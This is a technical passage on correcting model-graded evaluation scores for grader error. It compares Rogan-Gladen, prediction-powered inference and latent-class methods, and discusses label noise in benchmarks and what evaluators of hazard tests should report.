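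Chen and colleagues prove that prediction-powered inference has a lower variance than Rogan–Gladen in large samples unless the grader is perfect. They tested the methods on users' votes between chatbots, which stood in for experts' grades, and used about 10 percent of the votes for calibration. The 90 percent intervals were 76 to 96 points wide with Rogan–Gladen, 35 to 44 with ordinary prediction-powered inference and 27 to 30 with PPI++. But the graders in these tests were poor, with 1 − a − b between 0.14 and 0.46. For the much better grader in the table, 1 − a − b is 0.95, and Rogan–Gladen is only slightly worse than ordinary prediction-powered inference.

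Lee and colleagues, whose paper first appeared in 2025, favour Rogan–Gladen for a different reason. Prediction-powered inference requires the calibration answers to resemble the test answers, including in the share that are correct. If the calibration answers came from an older model with a true pass rate of 50 percent, the experts would have scored it half a percentage point higher than the grader did. Prediction-powered inference would add that half point to the grader's 95.1 percent for the newer model, giving 95.6 percent when the true rate is 98. Rogan–Gladen gives 98.0 percent, provided the grader's error rates are the same for both models.

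*Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (Shen, Balashankar and colleagues, 2026) presents a method meant to make better use of a small calibration set. It estimates the pass rate and both error rates together, using the experts' grades to limit the range of the error rates. This adds a little bias but reduces variance, and it keeps the estimated pass rate from exceeding 100 percent. The method's mean squared error was up to 9 percent lower than that of comparable methods, or up to about 30 percent lower when answers were also grouped by the grader's confidence. The gains were largest with few expert grades. Like prediction-powered inference, the method assumes that all the answers come from the same model.

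### Whether error rates carry over to the next model

A developer could save a lot of expert time by measuring a grader's error rates once and reusing them for every later model. This works if the grader's chance of making a mistake depends only on whether the answer is correct, not on which model wrote it.

Fiedler tested this assumption on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of the MMLU knowledge test. Two models, Mistral Large and Gemma 4 31B, graded answers from Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B. On the biology questions, Gemma 3's true score was 4.8 points higher than Qwen's. These are the estimates of its lead with Mistral Large as the grader:

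| Method | Estimated lead | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Raw scores | −12.7 points | −17.3 to −7.9 |
| Rogan–Gladen, shared error rates | −33.0 points | −49.3 to −19.4 |
| Rogan–Gladen, separate error rates | −0.2 points | −63.5 to +52.8 |
| PPI++, separate calibration | +14.9 points | +5.9 to +23.7 |

The raw scores put the wrong model ahead, and the correction with shared error rates made the mistake larger. The grader barely distinguished Gemma 3's right answers from its wrong ones, with 1 − a − b at 0.09, compared with 0.38 for Qwen's answers. The correction divides by 1 − a − b, and dividing by such small numbers magnifies any difference in the grader's error rates between the models. PPI++ put the right model ahead, but even its interval did not contain the true lead.

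Comparing 1 − a − b for the two models does not always reveal the problem. It would have in biology, where the difference was clear. On the mathematics questions, however, the interval for the difference included zero with both graders. With Mistral Large as the grader, the estimate corrected with shared error rates still put Gemma 3 behind by 8.9 points, with an interval from 3.0 to 15.6, when it was actually 0.3 points ahead.

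PPI++ relies on the same assumption. Fiedler shows that when its calibration set comes from another model, the only weight that removes the bias is λ = 1/(1 − a − b), and with that weight PPI++ is the same as Rogan–Gladen.

With a good grader, the division magnifies errors only slightly, but near the top of the scale even small differences in the false-fail rate can make the corrected score badly wrong. Suppose the grader fails 3 percent of an older model's correct answers and 5 percent of a newer model's. If the newer model's true rate is 98 percent, it scores 93.1 percent. Correcting with the older model's rate gives 95.9 percent, which is 0.73 logits too low. If the grader instead fails only 1 percent of the newer model's correct answers, the same correction gives an impossible 100.1 percent.

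Detecting a change from 3 to 5 percent would take about 1,500 correct answers from each model for an 80 percent chance of a statistically significant result. With 100 from each, the difference would have a standard error of 2.8 points. Few hazard evaluators could afford to check 1,500 answers per model, and checking 100 would miss most changes of that size. Having experts grade some of each new model's own answers is safer.

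Lee and colleagues suggest that error rates could instead depend on features such as the length or style of an answer. If a grader is lenient toward long answers, for example, the evaluator could estimate separate error rates for long and short ones. This helps only with differences the evaluator has thought to measure, so a newer model that uses a valid method missing from the rubric would still lose points.

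### A grader that never fails anything

*Catching One in Five* (Zhang, Wang and Lei, 2026) describes a case in which no correction was possible. It studied an AI agent that takes food and drink orders for a coffee brand in Singapore. An automatic check passed all 100 conversations in one batch, but human reviewers confirmed 23 separate defects in them.

With p = 100 percent and no false fails, the Rogan–Gladen formula becomes (1 − b)/(1 − b), which equals 100 percent for any false-pass rate b below 1, so the correction changes nothing. If the check passes every defective conversation, b is 1 and the formula is zero divided by zero. Prediction-powered inference would still produce an estimate, but all its information would come from the human reviewers.

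In a set of 220 conversations, the model grader noted a suspected bug in 125. But the automatic check ignored the grader's notes and scores, and failed a conversation only if the agent crashed, gave no response or broke a fixed rule. An evaluator who measured only the model grader's accuracy would have missed this, so calibration has to use the final verdict that goes into the published score.

A score of 0 on a difficult hazard test may mean that the model solved nothing, or that the grader failed every correct answer, perhaps because a program looks for the wrong string. The evaluator can check by mixing some expert-written correct answers in with the model's. If the grader fails those too, the 0 contains no information about the model.

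### When the experts are wrong too

All these corrections treat the experts' verdicts as correct. If the experts make mistakes, the corrected score approaches the pass rate the experts would have given, not the true one.

If experts misjudge 1 percent of answers, independently of the grader, on a test where 98 percent of answers are correct, they mark 2.96 percent of the answers as wrong, and a third of those are actually correct. The grader passes most of these correct answers, so its false-pass rate appears to be 33 percent instead of 2 percent. The Rogan–Gladen estimate is then 97.0 percent, which is 0.40 logits too low. More calibration answers would reduce the uncertainty in this estimate but not its bias.

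Comparing experts with each other can reveal some of their mistakes. In the coffee-agent study, two people independently looked for defects in the same 80 conversations. The first flagged 15 and the second flagged nine, and eight of these were the same. If every flag was right, the first person caught eight of the second's nine, and the second caught eight of the first's 15. This gives a rough estimate of how much each person misses, even without an answer key. But one of the eight conversations that only one person flagged had no real defect, so a better estimate has to allow for false alarms.

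Latent-class models do this. They treat the correctness of each answer as an unknown (the latent class) and estimate it together with the graders' error rates. The statisticians Philip Dawid and Allan Skene published the best-known version in 1979, for doctors who assess the same patients. It can start from a majority vote as a provisional answer key, then repeat two steps until the results settle:

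1. Estimate each grader's false-fail and false-pass rates against the provisional key.
2. Use those rates to recalculate the probability that each answer is correct.

The result can differ sharply from a majority vote. Suppose three graders are each wrong 5 percent of the time, and two fail an answer while one passes it. If half of all answers are correct, this one has a 5 percent chance of being correct. If 98 percent of all answers are correct, the chance is 72 percent, because correct answers that two graders wrongly fail then outnumber wrong answers that one grader wrongly passes.

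Two graders are not enough to fit this model. Each answer receives one of four combinations of verdicts, and the shares of these combinations must add up to 100 percent, so two graders provide only three independent figures for estimating five unknowns (the true pass rate and two error rates for each grader). Three graders provide seven figures for seven unknowns, which is just enough to estimate them but not to test the model's assumptions. Four graders provide 15 figures for nine unknowns, which leaves six for testing those assumptions.

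In 1980, Siu Hui and Stephen Walter showed that two graders can be enough if they score two groups of answers with different true pass rates. That gives six figures for six unknowns. The groups could be answers from an old and a new model, but each grader's error rates would have to be the same for both models' answers, which is the carry-over assumption again.

The most important assumption in these models is that graders make errors independently, given whether an answer is actually correct. If all the experts wrongly fail the same 2 percent of correct answers, the model counts their agreement as evidence that those answers are wrong. It would then estimate a true pass rate of 98 percent as about 96 percent, however many experts made the same errors. Some extensions allow for shared errors, but they need more graders or further assumptions about how those errors arise. Graders must also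 do better than chance, or the model can't identify which of its two classes contains the correct answers.

Estimating grader error also requires that a correct verdict exist. Kim and colleagues cite two experiments in which separate committees reviewed the same papers for NeurIPS, a large machine-learning conference. In both, one committee rejected about half the papers that the other accepted. A latent-class model would convert this disagreement into error rates, but some borderline papers probably had no correct verdict. The same may be true of a laboratory plan that might work for some scientists but not others.

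A model that scores near the top of the scale gives too few wrong answers to estimate the graders' false-pass rates. Evaluators can add answers from weaker models, but this works only if the graders' error rates are the same on those answers as on the stronger model's.

### Re-reading the verdicts

Evaluators often ask experts to re-read only the answers that the grader failed. This finds false fails quickly, but it can only raise the score because nobody checks for false passes.

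Having experts re-read only the failures can make a mid-scale score less accurate. Suppose a model gets 500 of 1,000 questions right, and the grader fails 3 percent of correct answers (a) and passes 10 percent of wrong ones (b). The grader passes 485 correct answers and 50 wrong ones, for a score of 53.5 percent. The experts will restore the other 15 correct answers, which raises the score to 55 percent, further from the true 50 percent.

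When the true rate is 98 percent, re-reading the failures can work very well. With a false-fail rate a of 3 percent and a false-pass rate b of 2 percent, the grader fails about 49 of 1,000 answers, 29 of which are correct. Counting those 29 as passes gives almost exactly 98 percent. But if b were 30 percent, the same procedure would give 98.6 percent, which is 0.36 logits too high. The evaluator can't tell these cases apart without checking some of the passes.

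An evaluator who samples both kinds of verdict can combine the results:

corrected score = p × u + (1 − p) × v

Here u is the share of re-read passes that the experts consider correct, and v is the share of re-read failures that they consider correct. The efficient estimator that Chen and colleagues study uses the same idea, but their experts grade a random sample of all the answers.

When a model's score is near the top of the scale, each failure is much more informative than each pass, so experts should re-read all the failures and only some of the passes. If they re-read all 49 failures and 151 of the 951 passes, the standard error is about 0.5 points, including the error from the chance selection of questions. Methods that use the same number of expert gradings, 200, on a random sample have a standard error of 0.8 points or more.

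If the experts find no mistakes in a sample of 151 passes, up to 2 percent of all the passes could still be wrong at the 95 percent confidence level. In the example, that would lower the score from 98.0 to 96.1 percent. To show that fewer than 0.5 percent of passes are wrong, the experts would have to check about 600 and find no mistakes.

As in an agreement study, the experts should read the passes and failures in random order, without seeing the original verdicts.

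### Whether the remaining failures are label noise

*Are LLMs Better than Reported?* (Nahum, Calderon and colleagues, 2024) offers support for the common assumption that when models reach about 95 percent on a test, most of the remaining failures come from bad questions or wrong reference answers. Four language models re-labeled 640 examples from four datasets that test whether a text is factually consistent with its source. Two experts then re-read the examples on which the models' combined verdict differed from the original label. Between 6 and 21 percent of the original labels were wrong, depending on the dataset, and correcting them raised models' measured performance by up to 15 percent.

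But the experts did not read the examples on which the models agreed with the original label. On a binary label, each correction could therefore only move the reference toward the models' combined verdict. The experts did not see either label, which makes the errors they found more credible, but any mistakes that the models shared with the original annotators stayed in the data. Correcting those mistakes would have lowered the models' combined score.

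Vendrow, Vendrow and colleagues (2025), in *Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?*, cleaned parts of 15 older benchmarks to create "platinum benchmarks", on which a perfect score should be possible. They inspected every question that at least one of several leading models got wrong, corrected wrong reference answers and removed ambiguous or contradictory questions. For most of the benchmarks, label noise accounted for more than half of the models' failures.

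Models still made real errors on most of the cleaned benchmarks, where none got every question right. Several failed a simple question about whether "it" is the pen or the coffee when someone stirs coffee with a pen and finds that "it got full of ink." The models date from January 2025 or earlier, so newer ones may answer these questions correctly. But the result shows why an evaluator can't treat all the failures on a nearly saturated test as noise without reading them.

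Knowing only that "more than half" of failures are noise leaves a model's true pass rate very uncertain on the logit scale. If a model scores 95 percent and 60 percent of its failures are noise, its true pass rate is 98 percent, or 3.89 logits. If 90 percent are noise, it is 99.5 percent, or 5.29 logits. If all of them are noise, it is 100 percent, and the logit is infinite.

Vendrow and colleagues note that their count of bad questions is a lower bound, since they would miss a question on which every model agreed with a wrong reference answer. They also found especially many problems in reading-comprehension tests, largely because the questions were too open-ended for anyone to list every acceptable answer. Open-ended hazard questions probably have the same problem.

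Another way to find bad items is to look for questions on which stronger models do worse. Land and Bikel fit each item's results twice, once assuming that a very strong model would always match the reference answer and once assuming that it never would. If the second fit is better, the reference answer is probably wrong. Of the 200 items this method ranked as most suspicious, 95 percent were mislabelled. GLAD, an older method related to latent-class models that also estimates each item's difficulty, reached 81.5 percent.

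The 95 percent figure is less certain than it looks, because GPT-5.4 decided which items were mislabelled after comparing several strong models' judgements. If strong models share a misconception, the method will flag a correct reference answer and GPT-5.4 may confirm the mistake. Land and Bikel counted every reference answer in GPQA Diamond, a set of expert-written science questions, as correct because judging them would have required specialists. GPQA Diamond is the closest of their benchmarks to a biological hazard test, so the audit's accuracy on such questions is unknown.

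An audit with high precision can still miss many of the errors. The method flagged 874 items, of which 81 percent were mislabelled or had no single best answer. The same was true of 3 percent of the more than 18,000 unflagged items, so the audit missed roughly four in ten of the bad items.

A hazard evaluator with a private test and results from ten models would have much less data than Land and Bikel, who had results from 114 models. On open-ended questions, a strong model may also lose points because the grader misreads its answers, so a suspicious pattern could come from the grader instead of the reference answer. Experts can still use the ranking to decide which questions to read first.

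### What to publish beside a score

Fiedler's checklist for reporting model-graded results includes whether a score is raw or corrected, how the evaluators corrected it, and whether they used the same calibration set for several models. It also includes the size of the calibration set, both of the grader's error rates with confidence intervals, and which sources of uncertainty those intervals cover. For comparisons between models, Fiedler also asks evaluators to report the difference in 1 − a − b.

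The most useful addition would be the counts behind these figures, for each model separately. For the re-reading example, they would fit in a small table:

| Grader's verdict | Experts: correct | Experts: wrong | Not re-read |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pass | 151 | 0 | 800 |
| Fail | 29 | 20 | 0 |

A reader can use this to calculate the raw score of 95.1 percent, the corrected score of 98.0 percent and the limit on false passes implied by the 151 re-read passes. Without the last column, a reader would see only the re-read answers and conclude that the grader fails 29 of 180 correct answers, or 16 percent, when the rate is about 3 percent. That estimate would be too high because the experts re-read every failure but only a sixth of the passes.

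The evaluator should also name the grader's exact version, publish the pass rule, explain how it treated refusals, and give the details about the experts that the STREAM (ChemBio) standard recommends. If two experts read some of the same answers, the evaluator should report how many times they agreed and disagreed. None of this reveals a hazardous question or rubric. Developers could also publish pass-or-fail results for each item under a random number, which would let outsiders look for suspicious items without reading them.

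Some scores will remain too uncertain to correct. In those cases, Fiedler advises evaluators to weaken their claims instead of choosing the method that gives the most favourable result. When the interval reaches 100 percent, as it did with 100 test answers and 100 calibration answers of each kind, the evaluator can publish the lower end, about 91 percent or 2.3 logits, and state that the data do not establish an upper limit.
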